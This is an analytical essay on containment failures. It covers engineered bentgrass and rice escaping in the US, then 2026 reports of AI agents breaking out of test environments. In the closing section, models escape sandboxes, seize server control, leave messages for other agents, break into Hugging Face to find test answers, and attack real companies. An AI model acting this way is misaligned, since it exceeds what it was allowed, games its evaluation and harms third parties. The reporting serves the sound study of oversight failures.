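Farmers had to sow StarLink every spring, so it began to disappear once they stopped. Creeping bentgrass, a perennial used on golf putting greens, persists without being resown and spreads through wind-blown pollen, flea-sized seeds and stems that take root as they creep along the ground. In the 1990s the lawn-care company Scotts and the seed company Monsanto began engineering a version that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sold as Roundup. With this version, greenkeepers could have sprayed a whole green and killed everything except the bentgrass.

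### The control area

In 2002 farmers planted 162 hectares of the new grass near Madras, in central Oregon, to produce seed. APHIS still regulated the grass, but the companies expected approval and applied for it in April 2003. Federal rules required that neither the grass nor its offspring persist in the environment. Oregon's agriculture department had set up a 4,500-hectare control area around the fields, with minimum distances between the engineered grass and compatible species. High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon* explains that the department picked this irrigated patch of dry country to protect the $1 billion grass-seed industry in the Willamette Valley, across the mountains. Farmers planted another 32 hectares in Idaho.

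The site was far from the seed industry, but wild creeping bentgrass already grew in the area, as did two relatives it can cross with, redtop and rabbitfoot grass. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, says she warned APHIS that allowing the seed fields amounted to deregulating the grass. The companies' *Petition for Determination of Nonregulated Status* (Frelich, Huber and colleagues, 2003) cites a similar warning from a 1999 working group of academics and industry representatives, which considered escape inevitable. The group thought escape would matter little, because herbicide resistance was unlikely to make the grass more invasive.

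### Pollen at 21 kilometres

In 2003, scientists from the US Environmental Protection Agency used the resistance gene as a tracer. They put out ordinary creeping bentgrass as sentinel plants, mostly on unfarmed land, and collected seed from bentgrasses already growing there. They raised seedlings from both, sprayed them with glyphosate, and tested the survivors for the engineered protein and gene.

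*Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass* (Watrud, Lee and colleagues, 2004) reported resistant offspring from 75 of the 138 sentinel plants and 29 of the 69 resident ones. Most of the gene flow was within 2 km downwind, but the farthest sentinel with resistant offspring was 21 km away and the farthest resident plant 14 km. Both distances are more than twice the width of a 4,500-hectare square, which is less than 7 km across.

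These are shares of plants, and a plant counted as positive if even one of its seedlings was resistant. The share of seedlings that were resistant was far lower, at 0.03% for resident creeping bentgrass, according to Zapiola and Mallory-Smith. Distant crosses were therefore rare, but they still reached about half of the plants the team checked.

### What the small trials had missed

The companies' petition relied on much smaller trials. In one, researchers detected transgenic pollen up to 292 metres from its source, and their model predicted that 0.02% of offspring would be transgenic at 311 metres. In another, the most distant test plants were only 15 metres from the engineered ones.

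Such trials miss distant crosses partly because nobody looks for them and partly because small plots release little pollen. If the number of distant crosses is proportional to the pollen released, a trial of a tenth of a hectare would take 1,620 seasons on average to produce a cross that 162 hectares would produce once a season. The petition cited an assumption that bentgrass pollen lives for three hours, long enough for a breeze of 7 km/h to carry it 21 km. Frelich and colleagues argued that Oregon's hot, dry summers would shorten the pollen's life.

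The 15-metre trial found no hybrids with redtop among 2,298,418 seedlings, but even that large a sample did not represent conditions around Madras. If the seedlings had been independent draws from those conditions, the true rate would almost certainly have been below about 1.3 in a million. In 2003 Zapiola and Mallory-Smith found 29 resistant seedlings among 14,351 from redtop plants in and around the control area, a rate more than a thousand times higher. The petition had suggested that the two species were partly isolated because they flowered on different dates and shed pollen at different times of day. That may hold for a small plot, but a large, varied landscape is more likely to contain some plants that flower at unusual times.

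The petition also argued that trials with isolated test plants would overestimate how far pollen spreads, because a plant in a dense field gets most of its pollen from its neighbours. This is a good argument about the purity of a neighbouring seed crop, but a lone plant on a canal bank is much more like the isolated test plants than like a crop. The petition made a similar mistake in pointing out that isolation distances had kept certified seed pure for decades. The lowest grade of certified field could contain up to 2% visibly off-type plants, so that record was poor evidence that no genes would escape.

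### Killing the survivors

In August 2003, after farmers had cut the grass and left it in the fields, two windstorms blew ripe seed heads out of the control area. Scotts destroyed the crop after the harvest and began killing the plants that had escaped.

Oregon State University researchers surveyed 610 km of canals, ditches, roadsides and pipelines between 2003 and 2006. They found no resistant plants outside the fields in the first year, before the scattered seed had grown. In 2006, three years after the crop was gone, 62% of the 585 creeping bentgrass plants they tested were resistant.

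Pollen alone cannot account for so many resistant plants. In 2003, 2.7% of the seedlings that Zapiola and Mallory-Smith grew from ordinary creeping bentgrass were resistant, and in 2006 none were. They concluded that much of the spread was by seed. Established resistant plants lived for years, and at least 90% of their offspring were resistant too.

Farmers and irrigation staff also pushed the percentage up by spraying the ditches with glyphosate to control weeds. Suppose that 10 plants in 100 are resistant and a spray kills 90% of the others. Only 9 ordinary plants survive, so the 10 resistant ones now make up 53% of the population, although no new resistant plants have grown. The 62% therefore shows that Scotts' removal programme had not eliminated the gene while the usual weedkiller was favouring it. It doesn't measure how many plants had escaped, or show that the programme achieved nothing.

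Zapiola and Mallory-Smith went back at least once a year from 2008 to 2016 and found resistant plants every time. Without glyphosate, the gene neither helps nor measurably harms the grass, so there is little reason to expect the gene to disappear on its own.

### The claim that hybrids were sterile

The petition stated that hybrids between creeping bentgrass and rabbitfoot grass had rarely been noted and that, in those cases, "the hybrids have been sterile". It cited work from 1960 and a 1997 assessment in which the US Department of Agriculture concluded that such hybrids would probably be infrequent, sterile and unimportant.

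In 2012 Zapiola and Mallory-Smith reported a transgenic hybrid of the two grasses, grown from seed collected from an escaped bentgrass plant, so the cross had happened in the wild. The petition's sentence may have accurately summarized the older literature, but the companies used it as a forecast, and a few sterile hybrids are weak evidence for a forecast. If botanists had examined ten hybrids and found them all sterile, up to 26% of such hybrids could still plausibly be fertile. One hybrid does not prove that the cross is common or troublesome, but even a sterile hybrid would make the clean-up harder, because a crew looking for creeping bentgrass may miss a plant that looks different.

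### Across the Snake River

In October 2010 a resident of Malheur County, on Oregon's eastern border, found a grass that Roundup did not kill and sent a sample to Mallory-Smith. It was the engineered bentgrass, and *GMO bentgrass found in Eastern Oregon* (Lies, 2010) reported that it was growing along several miles of irrigation canals.

These plants came from the Idaho fields, on the other side of the Snake River. GMWatch's *Scotts unveils eradication plan for GMO bentgrass* reproduces a news report in which a Scotts vice president says staff had monitored the land between the Idaho site and the river for several years and had never seen any escaped plants near the river. Mallory-Smith thought the grass had been in Oregon for at least two years by then. Scotts had searched the route it expected the grass to take and found nothing because the escaped plants were already beyond it, and the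 person who did find them was not looking for a transgene.

### From violation to deregulation

The Center for Food Safety, a group that campaigns against engineered crops, had sued the agriculture department over its handling of the grass. In February 2007 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the department had broken environmental law by allowing field trials without properly considering whether they needed an environmental review. In 2005 the department's own auditors had criticised its oversight of field trials.

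That November, Scotts agreed to pay $500,000, the largest civil penalty the law allowed. APHIS's *Noncompliance History* lists alleged violations at trial sites in 19 states between 1999 and 2005, as well as at an Idaho trial. The plants were still in the ditches after the settlement.

The first petition stalled during the environmental review. Federal land managers already used glyphosate to control ordinary bentgrass, and the Forest Service warned that deregulating the resistant version could harm all 175 national forests and grasslands. In 2015 the companies abandoned plans to sell the grass and submitted a second petition. APHIS signed an agreement with Scotts that September. *Where uncertainty grows* (Ellis, 2016) reports that Scotts agreed to survey for the grass and try to eradicate it in 2016, to spend the next two years offering technical help and incentives for good control, and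 to do less from the fourth year to the tenth. On that schedule, its last duties ended in 2025.

APHIS deregulated the grass in January 2017, despite objections from Oregon's agriculture department and in most of the nearly 6,000 public comments. Its rules let it refuse only if the grass was a plant pest, a category for organisms that physically harm plants, and being a weed was not enough. Wayne Parrott, a biotechnology expert at the University of Georgia, thinks the agency had no choice. Mallory-Smith called the decision "a total whitewash". Parrott is probably right about the law, since APHIS had never denied any of the 127 petitions it had received. But the decision also removed the boundary the grass was supposed to stay within, so a plant in a Malheur County ditch became an ordinary weed rather than evidence of a failed assurance. The county had declared the grass a noxious weed in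 2016, which made landowners responsible for removing it.

### How well the grass is under control

The companies argued that the grass differs from ordinary bentgrass only in its resistance to one herbicide, and that it is easy to kill mechanically or with other products. Virgil Meier, a plant geneticist who worked on it at Scotts and later at APHIS, points out that bentgrass has never been a weed in maize, soybeans or wheat. Scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency told The New York Times that the grass would probably not threaten the environment, although one of them called the escape "a cautionary tale".

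Control was weakest in irrigation ditches, where the grass thrives, traps sediment and slows the flow. In summer, when it was growing, glyphosate was the only herbicide people could legally use there. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency allowed growers to spray Reckon, a glufosinate herbicide, over water throughout the season, and Scotts handed it out free. Ellis (2017) quotes a local farmer, Bruce Corn, who used to have several of the plants and said it was now "really hard to find one". During spring spraying in 2016, Scotts had counted 424 plants in Malheur County and 441 in Jefferson County, where Madras is.

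These counts are encouraging but hard to check, because they come from Scotts's own spraying rounds and the company would not tell even the county weed board where it had treated plants. By 2018, according to High Country News, the grass was still growing in both Oregon counties and in Canyon County, Idaho, and no one thought full eradication was possible. It had not caused export problems. Dan Andersen, a Malheur County farmer who worked with Scotts on the clean-up and praised its efforts, expected the grass to surge back if people grew careless. Control reportedly cost $250,000 a year, which Scotts no longer had to pay after the summer of 2018.

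The companies were largely right that people could manage the grass, at least while somebody paid for it. But the assurance was that the grass would not persist, and people had to manage it because it did. Scotts could not recall the seed even if it cancelled the product, just as a developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them.

### Testing the confinement advice on this case

The National Academies' 2004 report on confinement came out two years after the Oregon planting, so the companies could not have followed it. The case is still a good test of its advice.

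The committee recommended redundancy, meaning several safety measures that do not fail for the same reason. If two barriers each fail once in 100 seasons, independently of each other, both will fail in the same season about once in 10,000 seasons. If a single storm can defeat both, they will fail together close to once in 100 seasons. In Oregon, the remote site, the control area and the isolation distances all relied on distance, and wind could carry pollen or seed across all three, so another kilometre would not have added an independent barrier.

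A biological barrier would have been more independent, but it might not have been enough. Male-sterile plants, which produce no working pollen, would have prevented the crosses that Watrud and colleagues detected. But they could still have set seed with pollen from ordinary bentgrass, and the storms carried seed. The engineered plant was also the mother of the rabbitfoot hybrid, which is why Zapiola and Mallory-Smith doubt that male sterility can contain a transgene. The developers would also have needed a way to stop seed.

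The National Academies also wanted developers to plan confinement early, because the need to recover their investment could bias their judgment once they had a product. By 2002 Scotts and Monsanto had spent years on their bentgrass and were growing seed before they had approval to sell it. An early review could have covered whether any outdoor site near wild bentgrass was suitable. The committee's options included choosing a different organism or abandoning the project.

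Its advice on scale is harder to follow. It recommended testing confinement techniques in every environment the organism might foreseeably reach, and assessing them at the scale of the planned release. For a perennial that spreads by itself, a full-scale test with the engineered plant is already a release, and a bad result comes too late. Developers could enlarge the plantings in steps, with sentinel plants far beyond the expected range each time, and stop at the first distant cross. That would limit the damage, but a small planting could still pass, as the 15-metre trial did with redtop. It would be safer to track pollen and seed from large fields of conventional bentgrass first, though this would be slower because conventional pollen lacks the engineered gene that made the Oregon pollen so easy to trace.

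The committee warned that monitoring should complement confinement and not replace it, because some escapes will go unnoticed and a reproducing organism is often harder to eradicate than to confine. The Malheur County plants had seeded along miles of canal before anyone identified them.

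## Unapproved crops in US food: who found them

A local resident found the bentgrass in Malheur County, and campaigners found StarLink in taco shells. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at who had found other escapes. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) lists six known cases in which an unapproved engineered crop entered the US food or feed supply, or crops meant for it:

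| Release | Cause | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| StarLink maize, 2000 | Cross-pollination; mixing after harvest | Third-party testing |
| ProdiGene maize, 2002 | Cross-pollination; plants that regrew after a trial | Government inspection |
| Bt10 maize, 2004 | Misidentified seed | Third-party testing |
| LibertyLink rice 601, 2006 | Not determined | Third-party testing |
| LibertyLink rice 604, 2006 | Not determined | Third-party testing |
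| Event 32 maize, 2008 | Under investigation | Developer's testing |

"Third party" here covers groups as different as a campaign coalition and a rice cooperative. The developers of Bt10 and rice 601 reported those releases to the government, so a reader relying only on official correspondence would give them too much credit for finding them, at least for the rice. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

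The release that government inspectors found was unusually easy to see because it was maize growing in a soybean field. In a maize field, nobody could have picked it out by eye. ProdiGene was growing maize engineered to make a protein for a pig vaccine, and in 2002 inspectors spotted some of it among the soybeans. They ordered the company to destroy the plants, but someone harvested the soybeans first and sent them to an elevator holding 500,000 bushels. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) caught the mistake before the elevator shipped anything and had all the soybeans destroyed.

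ProdiGene paid a $250,000 fine, repaid the cost of destroying the soybeans and agreed to outside audits of its trials. In 2004 an inspector found evidence of another possible release. A 2007 settlement barred the company from running any more trials.

### Rice from a finished trial

Aventis CropScience, the company behind StarLink, began testing a herbicide-tolerant rice called LLRICE601 in Puerto Rico in December 1998 and later tested it in four southern states. The trials ended in 2001, around the time Bayer bought the company. Bayer had no plans to sell LLRICE601, according to a USDA fact sheet, and had not asked for approval when the rice turned up in the food supply.

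In January 2006 a customer told Riceland Foods, the largest US rice cooperative, that its rice contained engineered material, according to a timeline by the Korean research institute KREI. *Genetically Engineered Rice* (Endres and Gardner, 2006) describes what happened next. Riceland first assumed that fragments of engineered maize or soybeans had got into the rice during shipping, and a laboratory could not identify such a small amount. In May Riceland collected more samples, and many tested positive for Bayer's trait. Riceland told Bayer in June, and Bayer told USDA on 31 July. USDA reviewed the safety data and checked Bayer's test before telling the public on 18 August. Riceland estimated the level at about six kernels in 10,000.

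LLRICE601 was in Cheniere, a conventional long-grain variety. Cheniere's foundation seed, the stock from which seed growers multiply a variety, also tested positive, which would explain how a small plot could affect so many farms. A Louisiana State University research station in Crowley had grown Cheniere and LLRICE601 between 1999 and 2001, under contract to Bayer, but that does not show how they mixed. Rice mostly pollinates itself, so Endres and Gardner thought pollen drifting between fields was an unlikely cause. They suggested leftover plants from a trial, birds, flooding, or a mistake during seed processing.

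No one looked into the question until five years after the last trial. USDA then spent more than 8,500 staff hours on it and visited over 45 locations. SeedQuest's *USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service concludes genetically engineered rice investigation* (2007) reproduces the department's announcement that it could not determine the route and would take no action against Bayer, because it lacked the evidence to reach a firm conclusion. The department was considering rules on how long developers must keep their records.

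### The second variety

After the first find, states and trade groups began testing other rice. In December 2006 the Arkansas State Plant Board reported that Clearfield 131, a long-grain variety sold by BASF, also contained engineered material, which was later identified as another Bayer line, LLRICE604. FoodNavigator-USA's *USDA identifies rice in latest GM contamination* (2007) reported that USDA stopped distributors from selling the seed, which farmers had been due to plant the following spring.

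This case was even harder to explain. The Crowley station had also grown LLRICE604 and Clearfield 131, but at different times, so direct cross-pollination was unlikely. KREI adds that the university's own seed samples contained no LLRICE604.

The second find came within four months of the first announcement, because people had started looking. Before then, a count of known releases would have included neither rice line. USDA's investigators tested 396 samples from 57 varieties harvested between 2002 and 2006, and found LLRICE601 only in Cheniere and LLRICE604 only in Clearfield 131. That is fairly good evidence that the two lines had not spread widely into other varieties, but it is not much evidence about other crops or genes. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said in a news report reproduced in GMWatch's *Probe into tainted rice ends* that, after all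 that work, there was no reason to think there were not more such genes still undiscovered.

### What it cost exporters

Japan banned American long-grain rice. The European Union required tests and rejected many shipments, which effectively ended a trade that had accounted for up to 10% of US long-grain exports. The EU had bought 198,000 tons in 2005, worth $67 million, according to the Center for Food Safety's *USDA report on biotech rice reaffirms agency's do nothing approach*.

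The total cost is uncertain. Greenpeace commissioned an estimate of $741 million to $1.285 billion worldwide, including lost exports, seed tests, cleaning and recalls. In 2008 a lawyer for rice growers suing Bayer expected to ask for about $1 billion. Both had reasons to favour a high figure. Endres and Gardner found a much milder effect on the futures market, where the price dropped sharply in August 2006 but recovered by the end of September. A farmer who could store the crop for a few weeks would have avoided most of that drop. But the futures price did not measure what growers lost by having no European buyer or no seed to plant. Their article also came out before the second find.

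Bayer asked for approval after the discovery. USDA granted it in November 2006, three months after announcing that the rice was in the food supply, because LLRICE601 resembled two lines the department had already approved. The approval removed the legal problem in the United States, but other countries could still refuse to buy the rice.

### Seed with the wrong label

Syngenta developed two similar kinds of insect-resistant maize, Bt10 and Bt11. It decided that Bt10 was unsuitable for sale and registered Bt11. But it mislabelled some seed containers, then bred from the Bt10 seed and sold it as Bt11, so Bt10 reached farms without crossing any physical barrier. The company estimated that farmers may have planted as many as 37,000 acres (15,000 hectares) of Bt10 between 2001 and 2004, or about 0.1% of US maize.

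Isolation distances, grower agreements and careful harvesting could not have helped, because everyone who handled the seed believed they were allowed to have it. Telling Bt10 from Bt11 required comparing the seed's DNA with a known sample of each line, since both contain the same insecticidal protein and a test for that protein could not distinguish them. A developer that mixes up its seed lines can honestly give a false assurance about where each one is.

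EPA reduced Syngenta's penalty from more than $6 million to $1.5 million, partly because the company had come forward and cooperated. USDA fined the company another $375,000. The European Union kept emergency checks on American maize until March 2007, although a trade group said exporters lost little market share because Syngenta paid for testing and for diverting affected grain.

### What developers reported from their trials

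Developers, rather than outsiders, reported most of the trouble at field trials. Between January 2003 and August 2007, USDA recorded 712 violations or possible violations of its rules and judged that 98 of them might have involved a release into the environment:

| Possible release | Number |
|---|---|
| Animals entered, ate or damaged the crop | 33 |
| Too little isolation, or poor control of flowering | 21 |
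| Weather damage | 17 |
| Seeds or other plant parts moved off the site | 16 |
| Plants persisted | 7 |
| Offspring appeared or persisted | 4 |

The rules required developers to report such incidents, and most of the reports came from them, which is to their credit. The reduction in Syngenta's fine suggests that candour could lower a penalty. But a trial manager can notice nearly everything in this table without a laboratory, such as a broken fence or a flattened plot. Pollen that has fertilised a plant in the next field leaves no visible sign. In Oregon, scientists detected bentgrass pollen 21 km away only because they grew the seeds and tested the seedlings.

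Anyone could buy taco shells or rice and send them to a laboratory. Outsiders rarely had a chance to find what developers missed around a trial plot, because they would have needed to know where it was, get permission to take plants from the surrounding land, and have a test for a gene that was not on the market. So the food record consists mostly of what outsiders found, and the trial record of what developers noticed and disclosed. The difference between the two records reflects who could test where more than it reflects where crops escaped more often.

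A case in Hawaii shows how much depended on the developer even when a regulator intervened. EPA inspectors found that a company had planted experimental maize in an unapproved location, and as part of a settlement the agency made the company test whether the gene had reached neighbouring fields. The first result suggested an escape. The company did not report it immediately, and EPA fined it $72,000, although the company's later tests showed that the first result had been wrong. The penalty was sensible, because developers who may wait until they are sure before reporting a positive result have time to explain it away before the regulator hears about it.

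### The missing reference samples

Federal inspectors looked over trial sites, checked records, took photographs and interviewed staff. They did not routinely test plants outside the plot for the engineered gene. USDA said it lacked the resources to develop the tests. When the department suspected an escape, it asked the developer for a test method and samples of the crop. Officials told GAO that developers had always cooperated, but no rule required them to.

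Without a reference sample, a laboratory can often tell that grain is engineered but not which line it contains. A general test is of little use for maize, because about 80% of the US crop was already engineered in 2008. Rice should have been easier, since nobody was selling engineered rice in the United States, but Riceland still lost several months because it thought it had found stray maize or soy.

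A more specific test needs checking against known material. The European Commission's reference laboratory, at the JRC, confirmed that a test for LLRICE601 reacted to that rice but not to other engineered crops, including its approved relative LLRICE62. Having the developer's test may not be enough. Dow gave USDA the test it had used to discover Event 32 in its own seed, but USDA said the test might not be sensitive enough for the low levels expected in seed on the market.

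Endres and Gardner recommended that developers submit a detection test for approval before planting a trial. EPA had made a similar demand after StarLink, but only for crops that produce a pesticide and had received a legal limit in food or an exemption from one. LibertyLink rice tolerates a herbicide and makes no pesticide, so the demand did not cover it.

### What a 2% to 4% violation rate means

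From 2005 to 2007, USDA inspected trials under 489 permits and found 18 (3.7%) out of compliance. It also made 754 inspections of trials under notifications, a simpler procedure for lower-risk crops, and found 17 problems (2.3%). GAO described this as a high rate of compliance.

Compliance was high on what inspectors could check. If one trial in five had sent pollen into a neighbouring field while keeping its records and distances in order, the inspectors would have reported the same 2% to 4%. The figures are evidence that most developers followed procedures, which probably reduces escapes, but they don't measure how often escapes occurred.

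They may also miss ordinary violations. For most permits, the policy was to inspect at least one site in each state, so a permit with 15 sites in seven states might get seven visits. If one randomly chosen site was breaking the rules, an inspector would have a 7 in 15 (47%) chance of visiting it. There is also a bias in the other direction, because USDA inspected only about a third of notification trials and favoured those with features such as a poor record or a large area. The trials it skipped may have been better run.

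EPA knew even less about the trials it regulated. It treated inspections as a low priority, left most of them to the states, and did not track how many permits the states had inspected.

### The industry's reply

GAO recommended that the three agencies responsible for engineered crops set up a joint programme to monitor crops already on the market. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO 2008) called this unnecessary and a poor use of limited government money, citing two decades of use with "absolutely no evidence of any health concerns". GAO agreed that none of the six known releases had shown any effect on human or animal health.

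The best support for this is that four of the six crops closely resembled ones regulators had already reviewed. A lack of reported illness would be much weaker evidence by itself, because nobody was systematically monitoring what people ate. The reply is also about harm, and exporters lost rice sales without anyone falling ill. BIO's point about priorities was stronger. The recommended programme would have concentrated on approved crops, so it might have missed the rice and Bt10, which came from lines their developers had never meant to sell.

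### Oversight since the audit

The agencies never created the programme, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented". The agencies did carry out two other recommendations, on publishing early food-safety reviews and sharing information.

GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found that USDA still had little data on how often engineered and conventional crops mixed. Officials said they had generally not asked farmers about it because nobody had specifically requested the information. A 2014 survey of organic growers found losses from mixing, at very low levels, but it left out the larger area of conventional crops that farmers sell as free of engineered varieties. GAO did not examine field trials because USDA's inspector general was reviewing them.

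USDA made 505 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year and found problems in 45, or 9%, according to APHIS's February 2026 slides, *BRS Stakeholder Meeting*. The rules and the mix of trials have changed since 2007, so the higher rate doesn't show that developers have become more careless. The department sent 128 notices of violation that year, 83 of which came from self-reports or reviews of records. Late or missing reports were the most common problem, but 11 violations involved an unauthorised release or planting in an unauthorised area. The biotechnology office's staff had meanwhile shrunk by 23%.

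A 2024 court decision returned USDA to its older rules, which it now wants to narrow. In June 2026 it sent the White House an interim rule that would exempt plants EPA already regulates and products USDA has previously reviewed and approved, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). In January, the federal biotechnology commission NSCEB had argued in *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) that reviewing familiar plants takes time away from novel ones that may need it more. That argument is reasonable for risk to plants, but LLRICE601 was a close relative of two approved lines, and an exemption for such relatives could mean that the next one found in commercial rice breaks no USDA rule. Importers could still refuse the rice, but they would need a test to find it.

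## AI models that left their test environments in 2026

Anyone could buy taco shells and have a laboratory test them, but people outside an AI company can't inspect its test environments. They learn of a breach only if they find a model on their own servers, the company tells them, or someone talks to a reporter, and all three happened in 2026.

### Who found the break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own monitoring detected the intrusion, and the agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company removed the intruder, brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was behind the attack, but guessed that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards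 defeated or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. During the investigation, commercial models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used a downloadable model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, had got out of a cybersecurity test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had assumed that the models could use nothing outside the test environment except its package server.

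In that announcement OpenAI said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert pointed to odd activity inside OpenAI's network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was the source when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

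Hugging Face found the break-in, OpenAI found a problem in its own network, and identifying the source took evidence from both companies. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

### What OpenAI had seen before July

OpenAI's July statement did not say when the trouble began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report trace it back to May:

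| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the cybersecurity test, but advise that they need not stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the package server; staff find that agents had taken administrator control |
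| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen a breach about eight weeks before the company publicly disclosed one. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Aventis was in a similar position in December 1999, when its own survey found growers selling StarLink for food.

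OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitors, so it was testing them on a case their builders had already studied. The alert on 27 June also reached people two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue, so an extra alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

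Most of these dates come from OpenAI alone. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour. The security news site breached.company reports that both groups worked on site without payment. It also corrected its early coverage, which had described one agent acting over a single weekend.

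### The network that was supposed to be offline

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day, Anthropic had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

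All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' hacking skills for several developers. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the connection.

In the most serious case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published malicious software on a public site. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

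As with Syngenta's mislabelled Bt10 seed, people in Irregular's case could follow every procedure correctly and still be wrong about what they had. Trying to load an outside web page from the test machine would probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that checking all the connections before the tests could have prevented the incidents.

The prompt was itself a false containment assurance, and it affected the models' behavior. One of them, Mythos 5, wrote early in its run that publishing the software would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

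Anthropic stresses that it found these incidents itself, and that the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Finding them is to its credit, but a breach from April had gone undetected for about three months, and might have stayed undetected if OpenAI had kept quiet. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic could easily have missed something that rare, because it had been reading only a sample of its transcripts, after the fact.

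### Meta, OpenAI again, and Google

Meta's case became public through the press. On 5 August, Jyoti Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said it involved no "sandbox escape". The same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test because the fictional target had the same name as a real domain.

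Many early accounts of these incidents left out Google. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, also during Irregular's tests. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* contacted it. By Irregular's account, Google already knew about them when Osmonbekov (2026) counted only three developers on 6 August, in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

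Google contacted the companies but said the breaches did not warrant public disclosure, because Gemini had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time it found that a target was real. Stopping was better than continuing, but Google was judging the harm from its own model's break-ins, and outsiders could not check that judgement while the incidents were secret. Other developers and testers would also have benefited from knowing that the problem was widespread.

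The developers' accounts also leave the cause of the Irregular cases a little unclear. The word "misconfiguration" suggests that someone set up a closed network incorrectly, but a source told Sabin that the tests typically had internet access and that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures. If so, each side may have set up its part correctly and misunderstood what the other was doing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction saying that a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet.

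### An escape, an open door and an invitation

The word "escape" fits only some of these cases.

| Cause | Cases | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| The models overcame a boundary | OpenAI's tests from May to July | Stronger isolation, and stopping at the first alert |
| The boundary did not exist | Irregular's tests for Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google | Checking the connection before each run |
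| The testers gave internet access on purpose | UK AI Security Institute, July | Written limits and live monitoring |
| The testers asked the model to get out | Claude Mythos Preview, April | An instruction to stop once outside |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, switched off some safeguards and gave its agents open internet access to see what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two challenges, sometimes against real people. Most of the cases involved Mythos 5. As far as the institute knows, these actions failed and caused no harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into someone else's software project, and a member of the public spotted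 the malware and warned others.

AISI's 16% rate is thousands of times higher than Anthropic's, but the two rates, like the percentages from different maize surveys, are not comparable. AISI counted unsanctioned actions by agents that were supposed to be online, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and most of its runs may never have accessed the internet.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, its published account of how it tested the model, describes a researcher asking an early version to try to escape from a secured environment and send a message. The model succeeded, which exposed a weakness in the environment, but the escape was part of the test. The model then posted details of its method on some obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do, and only this posting was a breach in the sense used for the other cases.

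Press accounts often didn't distinguish escapes from connections that testers had left open. Moon (2026) is headlined *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, but the article's summary blames a misconfiguration. *The Wall Street Journal* called the case a "breakout", and Osmonbekov's headline described agents at three companies as going "rogue". An escape is evidence that a model can defeat a barrier, whereas an open connection is mainly evidence that the testers were careless. Irregular's denial of an escape settles how the models got online, but doesn't explain why some of them kept attacking after they had evidence that the targets were real.

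### Was it the test or the model?

Developers attributed the incidents to their own mistakes in setting up the tests or to training that had made the models too willing to break rules.

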